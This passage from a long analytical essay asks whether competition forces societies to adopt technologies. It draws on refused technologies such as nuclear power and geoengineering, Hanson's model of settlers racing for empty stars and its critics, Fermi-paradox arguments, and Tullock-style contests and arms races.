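Loose regulation might not have made reactors cheap. The French reactor Flamanville 3 took 17 years to build and cost €13.2 billion according to its owner, or €23.7 billion according to the national auditors. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) blames overconfidence, poor organisation and the loss of industrial expertise. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, suggests that restriction may cause such losses of expertise. Builders usually learn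 to make a technology more cheaply with practice, so countries that stopped building reactors also stopped learning how to build them well. When most leading countries hold back together, they can remove some of the advantage that would have tempted them to build.

The United States Navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines during the decades when construction of civilian reactors had almost stopped. A submarine that can stay underwater for months gives a navy a large advantage over its rivals, while slightly cheaper electricity gives a country only a small advantage over its trading partners. The country had the same fears of radiation in both cases, but it gave up nuclear power only where doing so gave rivals little advantage.

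Some of the refusals are weakening. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes new investment from technology companies that need electricity for AI. It also warns that delays and cost overruns have ended earlier revivals. These companies are competing with one another, but they want reactors for the electricity, so this is mostly a case of the instrumental route.

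### "Resisted technological temptations"

Nuclear power is one of three cases that AI Impacts has studied in detail for a wider collection. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The other two cases are solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates:

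| Technology | Who held back | Value given up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents changed policy |
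| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

Korzekwa concludes that social norms, especially when regulators enforce them, can hold back technologies of enormous value. He is least sure that anyone able to act could have captured that value. For example, a vaccine two months earlier might have saved many lives without earning its manufacturer much more money.

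The competitive argument also depends on whether holding back put anyone behind a rival. In two of the cases, geoengineering and challenge trials, it mostly didn't. If one country cooled the planet, its rivals would benefit without paying for it. A drug company that refused to run challenge trials was at little disadvantage against others that faced the same ethics boards. These cases count against the idea that people will build whatever is valuable enough, but they hardly test whether people can refuse what their competitors are using. They also show that a norm can weaken without pressure from rivals. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

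In *Muddling Along*, Jeffrey Heninger gives a longer list of technologies that people have left undeveloped, including cloned soldiers and spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. He argues that it is much easier to stop people inventing something than to stop them copying it. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation shuts down one of these centres, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. Elimination and imitation both require at least one society to have the technology already, so if the few places that could invent it all hold back, other societies face no competitive pressure to adopt it.

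This protection disappears once someone else can invent the technology. Heninger thinks that Ming China delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years when it stopped sending its great fleets overseas in the early fifteenth century. No rival at sea forced China to continue, but China couldn't stop Europeans from building ocean-going fleets. Most of the worldwide pauses in Heninger's evidence have also lasted about fifty years. Competition that eliminates societies usually takes centuries to spread a useful trait, so fifty years is too short to show that a refusal could survive such competition.

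### More than one path

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has assembled a much larger collection. In a comment on the project, he counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed investigation. Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people never built some strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Some candidates may not be refusals. For example, petrol cars displaced electric ones early in the twentieth century, but the poor batteries of the time explain this at least as well as any cultural preference.

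Maas has also collected cases in which societies developed along different technological lines. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, became the centre of a complex hierarchical society without a writing system. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that such cases suggest there are more viable paths than we would naively assume, even if their number is limited.

Most of the cases are premodern, so a determinist can reply that they arose under weaker pressures. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism created an economic "force field" that gave technical change a more predictable direction. Maas answers that premodern societies also innovated, and that slower change makes the effects of one invention easier to study before the next arrives. Historians also disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so we can't safely dismiss every path that didn't lead to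 it.

This is a good reason to study premodern societies, but it doesn't answer the reply about competition. Cahokia's neighbours had no writing either, so they could not use it against Cahokia. Two technologies can survive for a long time on opposite sides of an ocean even if one would quickly displace the other when they met. Societies that kept a different technology while in regular contact with rivals are better evidence that competition can allow several ways of life to persist. Maas notes that farming states tended to outcompete or enclose neighbouring tribes of herders, but that some peoples without central bureaucracies prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Many of these peoples, however, depended on land that empires found hard to hold.

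### When a refusal can last

A simple calculation brings these cases together. Let c be the yearly cost of adopting a technology, including whatever people dislike about it. Let p be the chance in any year that a rival exploits its absence, and L the loss if that happens. Refusing is cheaper on average if

pL < c.

Suppose c is 10 and L is 1,000. If a rival would strike in one year out of 50, refusing loses an average of 20 a year, which is more than c, so the society should adopt. If isolation reduces the risk to one year in 500, the average loss is only 2, and the society can refuse. It can also refuse if the risk stays at one in 50 but L is only 250, because the average loss is then 5.

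Tokugawa Japan had a very low p for two centuries. The United States had a dangerous rival in the Cold War, but its nuclear weapons reduced what it could lose by giving up biological weapons. Countries that restrict nuclear power lose a little money each year, but being slightly poorer is unlikely to get them conquered, because states have rarely ceased to exist since 1945.

Verification, the ability to check what a rival is doing, helps a state only if it would otherwise have to adopt a technology as a precaution. Verification lets the state wait until the rival acts, provided there is still time to catch up. The shoguns needed guards and gun registers because a lord who armed secretly could have overthrown them. The United States could do without inspectors because Soviet cheating threatened it less. Naval treaties are a harder test, since a rival's hidden lead in warships might decide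 a war.

A refusal with both a high p and a high L should end badly. The usual example, though an uncertain one, is the Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered it in 1516–17. The historian David Ayalon argued in 1956 that the Mamluks' elite horsemen despised handguns and left them to low-status troops, and that this helped the Ottomans win. Robert Irwin has since argued that Ayalon exaggerated the horsemen's contempt for guns. The desertion of a Mamluk commander also contributed to the defeat.

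Historians may undercount the societies that refused a technology and were destroyed as a result, because conquered societies often leave poor records. Suppose 100 societies refuse some weapon, and rivals destroy 60 of them. If historians know about all 40 survivors but only ten of the others, refusal will seem to have succeeded 80 per cent of the time, when it succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. Maas acknowledges a similar survivorship bias in the history of competition between societies. But successful refusals can be hard to find too, especially when people abandoned an idea before building anything.

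Appealing stories also spread further than accurate ones. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's account attracted readers in the 1970s who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons, and English-language writers on gun control were still repeating it decades after Japanese historians had rejected it. Secrecy creates false examples as well. A 1975 list of countries that had renounced biological weapons, based on the convention's membership, would have included the Soviet Union, which had a secret biological weapons program.

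## Would competing settlers use up the resources of space?

The Tokugawa shoguns could control the movement of guns because travellers had to pass guards on the main roads, but nobody could guard the routes between the stars this way. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers would behave if they spread through space for a very long time and nobody could hold back those in front. The paper is the best-known formal model of competition producing behaviour that few people would choose. Its settlers compete to reach empty stars first, so none of them has to conquer another.

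### A race for empty stars

Hanson calls the stars "oases" in a desert of nearly empty space. A "seed" is a vessel that can start a colony at an oasis. The colony turns local material into equipment and launches more seeds.

The model assumes that settlers differ in what they value and that colonies are free to act on those differences. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first seed to arrive keeps it. Every colony has the same technology, which no longer improves. Nothing travels faster than light, and no other civilization is close enough to interfere.

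Suppose nearly all the settlers would like to stop at a pleasant star and write poetry for ten thousand years, while a few would rather keep going. Those few and their restless descendants settle the stars ahead. The poets keep their star and come to no harm, but eventually there are none at the leading edge of the wave of settlement, however common they are elsewhere.

The speed of the leading edge depends on how long seeds fly and how long colonies wait before launching. If stars are 10 light years apart, a seed flying at half the speed of light takes 20 years to get from one to the next. If the new colony spends 30 years building seeds, the settlers advance 10 light years every 50 years, or at 20% of the speed of light. If it spends only 20 years, they advance at 25% of the speed of light.

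A colony that launched too soon would have too few seeds, because dust, radiation and breakdowns destroy most of them on the way. Hanson writes the expected number of seeds that arrive safely from each colony as

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for launching equipment, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive. Suppose R starts at 1 and doubles every two years, a seed costs 1, and half of the remaining seeds fail in every light year. Then 2^10, or 1,024, seeds have to set out for one to survive a flight of 10 light years.

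| Years at each star | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive, on average | Speed of advance (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 512 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 2,048 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.20 |

Settlers who leave after 18 years are the fastest, but their numbers halve in every generation. Those who stay 30 years have the most offspring, but they find the stars ahead already taken. If each generation covers a distance x in a time T, the settlers who hold the leading edge are those who

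maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

At the front nearly every star is empty, so a seed that survives the flight will probably found a colony. Suppose the colonies there stay 22 years and each founds two more. One of them could leave slightly earlier, still replace itself, and get ahead of the rest. Its descendants would then hold the front, and one of them could leave earlier still. Stays would keep getting shorter until they reached the limit, 20 years in this example, below which the line would die out. At a stable leading edge, only one of the seeds that a colony launches survives to found another colony.

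Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson compared this with plants that scatter thousands of seeds and leave one successor on average. He also pointed out that on a round front each generation has a larger surface to cover, so settlers would slow down a little and let more seeds survive.

The settlers also choose how far and how fast their seeds fly and how much to spend on "hardness", a seed's ability to survive the journey. If seeds are twice as hard, half of them survive two light years instead of one. For one seed to survive the 10-light-year flight on average, a colony then has to send only 2^5, or 32, instead of 1,024. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 32 times as much on each seed. Doubling hardness reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so on a journey that one plain seed in a trillion survives, a million seeds of double hardness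 would produce as many survivors as a trillion plain ones.

In the example, a colony that stayed 40 years and sent its seeds 20 light years would also advance at 0.25 of the speed of light. If its growth were still accelerating, the longer stay would more than double its range, and colonies that waited longer would advance faster. Hanson therefore finds that, when the risk per light year is constant, settlers at the leading edge wait until growth at their star has begun to slow. If the first settlers from Earth followed similar strategies, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed too.

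### What the fire leaves behind

The model in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" predicts that settlers use up only some of each star's useful resources, despite what the title suggests. They turn whatever supports fast growth into seeds, nearly all of which die on the way, and leave alone anything that takes too long to produce a return. Hanson compares the wave of settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

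He wanted to explain why the sky looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that nothing around them intercepted even 1 per cent of their light. If civilizations build structures to collect starlight wherever they go, then none has settled those stars. But if such structures take too long to recover the resources used to build them, a wave of settlers could have passed through long ago without building any.

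Settlers would also stop trying before they had filled every suitable star, and the Sun could be one that they missed. As a region fills up, more seeds reach stars that are already occupied. If a colony can launch at most 1,000 seeds, its line can't continue once fewer than one in 1,000 finds an empty star, even if every seed survives the flight.

The burnt region might not stay empty either. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, settlers who have fallen far behind the front mostly gamble on catching up, but a few colonies leave behind some people and equipment to give up the race and develop their own star. Those who stay then resettle the deserted stars around it, and the region becomes "lively and full".

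Selection favours settlers who use all their resources, but only weakly. In the example, a colony that leaves 1 per cent of its resources unused needs about 11 extra days to make up the loss. After 10,000 stops, enough to cross the Milky Way in 400,000 years, its descendants would be about 290 years behind rivals who used everything. Over that distance, other differences between settlers could easily matter more.

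### Racing with finished technology

Hanson's model assumes that technology is already fully developed, so it can't show that competition produces technology. He made this assumption because inventions are hard to foresee, and he thought we could say something about people a million years from now only if they had long since reached physical limits.

The model shows which inventions would help a colony win the race. If a colony learned to make seeds twice as hard with the same resources, it could leave after 10 years instead of 20 and advance at 0.33 of the speed of light instead of 0.25. A colony that kept this secret would soon be alone at the front. But the model doesn't cover how hard such a discovery would be, or whether colonies that move on every 20 years would do much research. People far behind the front might do the research instead and send the results by radio, which would eventually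 overtake settlers moving at a quarter of the speed of light.

Hanson finds that once the wave has settled into a steady pattern, settlers have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. He suggests that this might apply to research in a future model. Even then, the race would reward faster growth, tougher seeds and better navigation, and it would give settlers no reason to pursue an invention that didn't help them reach the next star.

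Hanson also lists several gaps in the model. The most serious, in his view, is that slower settlers with different preferences might follow the first wave and use what it left. If they started from the same place and travelled at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach less than half of the volume it reached, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Faster followers would require a more complicated model. The model leaves out collisions with waves from elsewhere and most of the unevenness of space. Attitudes to risk, cooperation among colonies behind the front, and changes in their preferences need more work, as does the beginning of the process, when technology would still be changing.

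Hanson's argument requires variation and transmission, as any selection does, and it also requires settlers to spread through enough generations. In the later essay, he estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his whole set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, although others sometimes treat the model as a forecast.

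### Fewer and longer voyages

Crossing the Milky Way in steps of 10 light years takes about 10,000 generations, which is plenty of time for selection to act. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers much longer voyages. He and Stuart Armstrong had earlier calculated that a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes straight to every galaxy within reach, where each probe's offspring would settle the stars. This takes only a few generations, so the settlers at the front would still be much like those who set out. Hanson's later essay rules this out by assuming that nobody can build a seed that travels a million light years quickly and reliably in one voyage.

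Groups could still compete before they left. Suppose a civilization can turn matter completely into energy. It makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The speed of the probes is then

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. If 60 per cent of the resources go into probes, they travel at 0.8 of the speed of light. If only 10 per cent do, they travel at 0.995 of the speed of light, but there are only a sixth as many. A small increase in speed therefore costs a great many probes.

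If two groups leave the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything, because it can send equally heavy probes to the same targets and use its extra energy to get there first. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets, but the richer group could match that too, so the poorer group's best hopes are secrecy and luck.

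A poorer group could also win by gathering resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its rival can travel at only 0.55 of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and then uses their energy to travel faster, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it has to spend more than seven years gathering resources, but no more than 40. The richer group could have avoided defeat by doing the same.

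A group may also do better to stay at home and improve its technology. If a later ship would fly at v₂ instead of v₁, waiting d years to cover a distance L is worthwhile when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

For a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year to launch is worthwhile if it raises the travel speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might therefore wait until they reach technological maturity, although the poorer group would be tempted to launch early and in secret. Unlike in Hanson's model, competition here gives settlers a reason to finish improving their travel technology, provided that the improvements come before rivals claim the best targets.

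According to Sandberg, the race would use up little of space because launching probes takes little energy compared with what is within reach. He estimates that one solar system could send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of 10^15 stars, roughly the number in a large cluster of galaxies, at 96 per cent of the speed of light. Higher speeds take more energy, but a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so giving each probe 100 million times as much energy would require resources from a sphere only 464 times as wide. If the original launch used all the resources around one star, the faster one would use everything within about 1,800 light years, while the reachable universe extends about 15 billion light years.

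The dangers of high speed also limit how much energy is worth using, because past some speed extra energy would mostly destroy probes sooner. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the thin gas between the stars would expose each square metre of a probe's front to 46 kilowatts of radiation. Dust grains would be worse, as each impact would cause an explosion.

Sandberg allows two exceptions. Settlers might try to cross a dangerous region by sending enormous numbers of probes in the hope that one survives. Rivals already at the speed limit might also launch more and more probes to improve their odds. He also warns that once groups are too far apart to coordinate, bad rules or no rules could still lead to enormous waste.

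The essay *Relativistic Colonization* is less reassuring, and concludes that a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it, could end up as rocket fuel. It describes probes that gather material and copy themselves while still moving, so that a swarm arrives everywhere in a galaxy at once. If an ordinary probe reached a galaxy 100,000 light years wide and the swarm arrived 20,000 years later, the probe's offspring could have spread at most 20,000 light years, and the swarm would take most of the rest. Competition would favour ever faster swarms, which would throw matter backwards as they accelerated, making that matter hard for anyone behind them to use.

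A commenter objected that a probe would have to stop for its fuel or accelerate the fuel to its own speed, and that either would take a huge amount of energy. Reaching 0.999 of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy as reaching 0.99, and the speed increases by less than 1 per cent. The objection is good if nobody else is heading for the same place. But over a billion light years the extra speed saves about nine million years, and a group that expected a rival might use the extra energy. If swarms of this kind are possible, Sandberg's reassurance applies mainly to settlers who have no close competitors.

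### Settlers who put off enjoying themselves

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman objected to Hanson's conclusion for a different reason. He imagined a contest between Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who only want to expand. The Locusts seem certain to win. If the Eudaimonians in the earlier example spent half of each colony's resources on good lives, they would have to stay at each star for 22 years instead of 20. After 100,000 light years they would be 20,000 years behind the Locusts.

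But settlers who want to produce good lives can wait until the race is over to do so. Shulman's Eudaimonians first expand almost as fast as they can until they have reached the most distant galaxies available. Their only disadvantage during the race is that each probe has to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman estimated that these instructions might add one part in a billion to the data on board and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the rival Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. Random events such as collisions with dust would affect the race far more.

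Even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if space were unlimited, but the race has an end because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expected settlers to become less tempted to burn resources for speed as fewer unsettled stars remained.

The Eudaimonians also have to keep the same plan for billions of years. Shulman thought they could, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors much more reliably than living things can. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep much of the space behind the front, but said that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The Eudaimonians also have to be among the leaders from the start, and be able to keep latecomers from taking a star while they wait.

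Sandberg, Shulman and Hanson therefore disagree partly because they make different assumptions about physics and engineering.

| Question | Settlers burn more if | Settlers save more if |
|---|---|---|
| How far can one voyage go? | A few light years, so the race lasts thousands of generations | From galaxy to galaxy, so it lasts only a few |
| What does extra energy achieve near the speed limit? | It still wins races | Very little, because dust and radiation destroy faster probes |
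| Can settlers keep a star they have claimed? | No, so they use it before someone takes it | Yes, so they can save it |
| Do instructions survive copying? | No, so new kinds of racer keep appearing | Yes, so a plan to stop racing can last |

Hanson and Sandberg both assume that settlers can usually keep what they claim. Sandberg's reason is that a defender could destroy a star's resources instead of surrendering them, leaving an invader with nothing. They disagree mostly about the length of voyages. Short voyages make the race a long process of selection, while long ones make it depend more on who leaves first and with how much energy. Nobody has built an interstellar seed, so there is little evidence for either assumption.

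### Would aggressive civilizations destroy themselves first?

Some astronomers have argued that selection works in the opposite direction, and Hanson quotes two versions. Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote in 1983 that civilizations devoted to territory and violence would not last long after inventing weapons able to destroy them. The survivors would have learned to live with others in mutual respect, so they would be the least likely to conquer the galaxy. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the huge distances between stars would force every civilization to face limits to growth. Only those that gave up material growth for other goals would survive, so stable, ethical and spiritual civilizations would come to fill the galaxy.

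Newman and Sagan (1978) had already calculated, in *Galactic Civilizations*, how slowly such civilizations would spread. They treated settlement as a kind of diffusion, with a formula much like the one Fort uses for early farmers. They assumed that the population grew by 0.01 per cent a year and that one person in 100 million emigrated each year. The frontier would then advance at a few millionths of the speed of light, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft, and settlers from the nearest civilization would need about 30 million years to reach Earth. With no population growth, they would need 13 billion years.

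These figures assume that settlers behave alike and move at a rate set by the average. In Hanson's model, the average matters much less because the fastest viable settlers determine the speed of the front. If a few settlers left a slow civilization and advanced at a quarter of the speed of light, they would travel tens of thousands of times faster than Newman and Sagan's wave.

The two kinds of selection could also happen one after the other. Sagan and Newman describe a test that civilizations face at home, while Hanson describes what happens to the descendants of those that leave. A civilization could become peaceful, survive its dangerous weapons, and then gradually produce a racing frontier. For Sagan and Newman, preventing this requires peaceful habits to hold "with very high precision" in every state and every individual. That would be hard to maintain over 10,000 generations of isolated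 colonies. But if error-correcting computers could preserve the plans of Shulman's Eudaimonians, they might preserve peaceful habits too.

Hanson's settlers don't have to be violent. They win by reaching empty stars first and could be polite to anyone they met, so a process that removed every warlike civilization might leave them untouched. Papagiannis's argument could also apply to peaceful settlers because it is about growth itself. In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), he held that a civilization could last millions of years only with practically zero growth in its use of matter and energy, because it could not realistically bring resources from other stars.

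Papagiannis may be right about the limits to growth around the home star. But a seed doesn't have to send anything back, and its descendants can keep growing wherever they land. In Hanson's model, settlers leave just when growth at home is slowing. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilization that allows exponential growth at its frontier but restrains it further in, wherever resources run short. Such a civilization would stay within the limits Papagiannis describes and still expand.

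Suppose half of all colonies in the earlier example destroy themselves before launching any seeds. The survivors then have to launch twice as many, which takes two more years of growth, and the front slows from 0.25 to 0.24 of the speed of light. If nine in ten destroy themselves, the survivors have to stay nearly 27 years, but the front still advances at 0.21. Even a high rate of self-destruction would do little to slow the race once settlers had spread out, if colonies failed independently. Self-destruction could prevent the race only by destroying nearly every civilization before it left home.

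*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) develops Papagiannis's argument for that earlier stage. It suggests that we see no aliens because fast-growing civilizations can't sustain exponential growth, and so either slow down or collapse. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) compares settlers with parasites, and simulates civilizations with different strategies towards the planets that support them. Both papers accept that sustainable civilizations would spread much more slowly, if they spread at all. The 2011 paper on self-replicating probes argues in response that collapse would have to come before interstellar settlement on virtually every home world.

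Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call the underlying mistake the "monocultural fallacy". The fallacy is to apply a motive that might explain one culture at one time to every culture of every species throughout history. If each of 1,000 civilizations had a 1 per cent chance of ever producing fast settlers, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Wright and colleagues also find errors in earlier estimates of how slowly settlers could spread, and calculate that even slow settlers would fill a galaxy in less than a billion years.

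This is a strong reply to arguments from taste, such as a widespread dislike of travel, but a weaker one to arguments from self-destruction, because the same physics applies everywhere. If some easily discovered weapon destroyed almost every civilization that learned to build spacecraft, their failures would not be independent and the calculation would not apply. Sagan and Newman's argument depends on a danger of roughly that kind, which nobody has identified.

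### Looking for the settlers

If fast settlement is possible and civilizations are common, we might expect to see some sign of it. Hanson's 1998 model allows a wave of settlement to have passed without leaving much, but it predicts that a wall of new settlement should be visible somewhere. Near us, the resources that support the fastest growth should be rarer than we would expect from physics alone, and there might be abandoned mines, launchers or dead seeds where those resources used to be. Until somebody finds such traces, the quiet sky is no better evidence for the model than for the simpler explanation that nobody has come.

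Wright and colleagues disagree with Hanson about what settlers would leave unused. They argue that intelligent life can keep increasing its energy supply until it approaches physical limits, and so might eventually collect a large share of a galaxy's starlight. This energy would end up as waste heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. Hanson's settlers would not build starlight collectors during the race because the returns come too slowly, but people who stayed behind might build them afterwards.

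The galaxy could also be partly empty without a race. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, modelled settlement without assuming anything about the settlers' motives. By their simplest formula, settlers would cross the Milky Way in about 11 million years, a small fraction of its age, if their ships flew at 1 per cent of the speed of light, had a range of 10 light years, and set out after a century of preparation. But if colonies eventually die out and only some planets are suitable, the galaxy can reach a balance in which many suitable worlds, perhaps including Earth, are empty at any given time, even if no settlers have used up the resources there.

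Hanson has since changed his approach. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. They start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared early, since many stars will keep shining long after the Sun has died. They propose that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any species that evolves in unoccupied space has to do so before then. These civilizations expand so fast that by the time light from one reached us, its settlers would not be far behind.

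They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. On their website, Grabby Aliens, they estimate that such civilizations appear about once per million galaxies and expand at more than half the speed of light. If loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones like ours, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet ones for each loud one before we could expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy.

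The 2021 model does not confirm Hanson's 1998 model. In 1998, Hanson suggested that we see no sign of aliens because settlers might have passed through and left little trace. In the 2021 model, settlers leave obvious traces but have not arrived yet. The 2021 model also fits a single expansion speed to observations instead of deriving it from competition among colonies. If its assumptions are right, it is evidence about how often expanding civilizations might appear, but not about whether they waste the resources they find.

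The estimate of how often settlers appear depends on how visible they are. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without producing an obvious frontier. If so, our not seeing one is much stronger evidence against bright, galaxy-wide industry than against expansion.

If the 2021 estimates are roughly right, the race for empty stars would also end before the expansion of the universe would end it. Hanson and colleagues expect each loud civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and think we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Settlers who had until then competed to reach unclaimed stars first would have neighbours at their border, and would need to be good at something else.

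## Does competition lead to complete technology or only to arms races?

Hanson's settlers already have fully developed technology when their race begins. Before a civilization reaches that stage, competition might drive it to technological maturity, or it might produce only better ways of beating rivals.

Bostrom's technological perfection and an arms race can look the same for a long time, because both produce better steel, faster computers and more powerful engines. But people are trying to increase different things in each, so they differ in what they build, what they neglect and when they stop.

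| | Technological perfection | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| **What people try to increase** | Their ability to get what they value | Their advantage over rivals |
| **What they build** | Whatever is worth more to them than it costs | Whatever could shift the balance, even if it has no other use |
| **What they neglect** | Whatever they have no use for | Whatever helps all rivals equally, or comes too late to affect the contest |
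| **Where the process ends** | When further improvements cost more than they are worth | When one side wins or gives up, when both agree to stop, or when they ruin each other |

Rivalry can be very effective at spreading a technology that it gave nobody a reason to invent. Suppose Esk and Tarn both have canals, and someone could invent a pump that would raise harvests by a fifth in any valley that used it. Neither valley could keep the pump secret. Farmers who wanted more grain would gladly pay the inventor. Elders who cared only about the ridge would not, because once both valleys had the pump they would be as evenly matched as before. But if someone invented it anyway, the elders in each valley would have to install it for fear that the other valley would.

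Neither an agent's pursuit of its goals nor an arms race has to lead to technological maturity. An agent with modest aims might stop improving its technology early, though Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have uses for much more. It could build computers to improve its planning, and stronger defences to protect the planet. An arms race could stop at any level of technology.

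### Effort that cancels out

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of a contest in 1980. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets back what they spend. A rival that spends x, while the others together spend Y, expects to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

It should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. The rivals are equal, so they all spend the same amount, and Y is (n − 1)x. Each therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², for a total of (n − 1)V/n. The results for a prize of 100 are as follows.

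| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3% | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 0.01 |

As more rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the full value of the prize. The spending improves nobody's chances: two rivals who spent 1 each instead of 25 would still have an even chance of winning, and each would be 24 units richer on average.

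Nothing in this contest raises capability. If the rivals spend the money on wages, fuel and shells, they start the next round where they started the last one. Hoffman's tournament of kings is a similar contest, but it produces better guns because Hoffman also assumes that rulers learn from fighting and copy each other's improvements. Spending raises capability only if some of it buys lasting knowledge, and it raises the capability of all the rivals only if that knowledge spreads.

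Adding rivals can then help or hinder technology, depending on whether they duplicate each other's research. Suppose all their spending goes to research, and each unit of spending produces one discovery. If they study different things and the results eventually leak out, two rivals add 50 discoveries to common knowledge and ten rivals add 90. If they all work in secret on the same problems, two rivals add only 25 and ten add only 9, because every rival makes the same discoveries.

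Real arms races fall somewhere in between. In the 1950s the United States Air Force and Army developed two missiles, Thor and Jupiter, with nearly the same range at nearly the same time. The duplication was partly waste and partly insurance, since either design might have failed. Because both services belonged to the same country, they could share what they had learned afterwards, but Soviet engineers working on similar problems could not consult them.

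### Electricity and submarines

A race for advantage would lead to broad capability if the advantage came from broad capability. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that it often does with general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving for a long time, spread into many industries and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect.

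Their main example is electricity. In 1911 a popular magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would use invisible electric currents to blow up enemy ammunition from a distance. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical systems for aiming guns. HMS *Dreadnought* and the ships that copied it relied on electrical communications and range-finding to make their heavy guns useful at long distances. Electricity also made factories more productive, which mattered at least as much. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

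Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out which benefited more from electricity. The Russian armed forces saw its value early. They trained scientists, subsidised companies and were among the leaders in electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when war cut off imports in 1914, its factories could not make the missing parts. At Tannenberg that August, the Germans could follow Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages. Germany took 100,000 prisoners. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry, and its navy used intercepted radio signals to track German submarines.

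Ding and Dafoe check whether Russia was simply poor and badly organised by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with them. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This suggests that a government can create a narrow military technology with a small group of specialists, but can't create a general-purpose one without a broad civilian industry. The comparison is useful, although the figures for ships sunk are weak evidence that the British and Russian submarine fleets were nearly equal. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic and Russia's main class sank eight, but Britain had sent only a small flotilla there.

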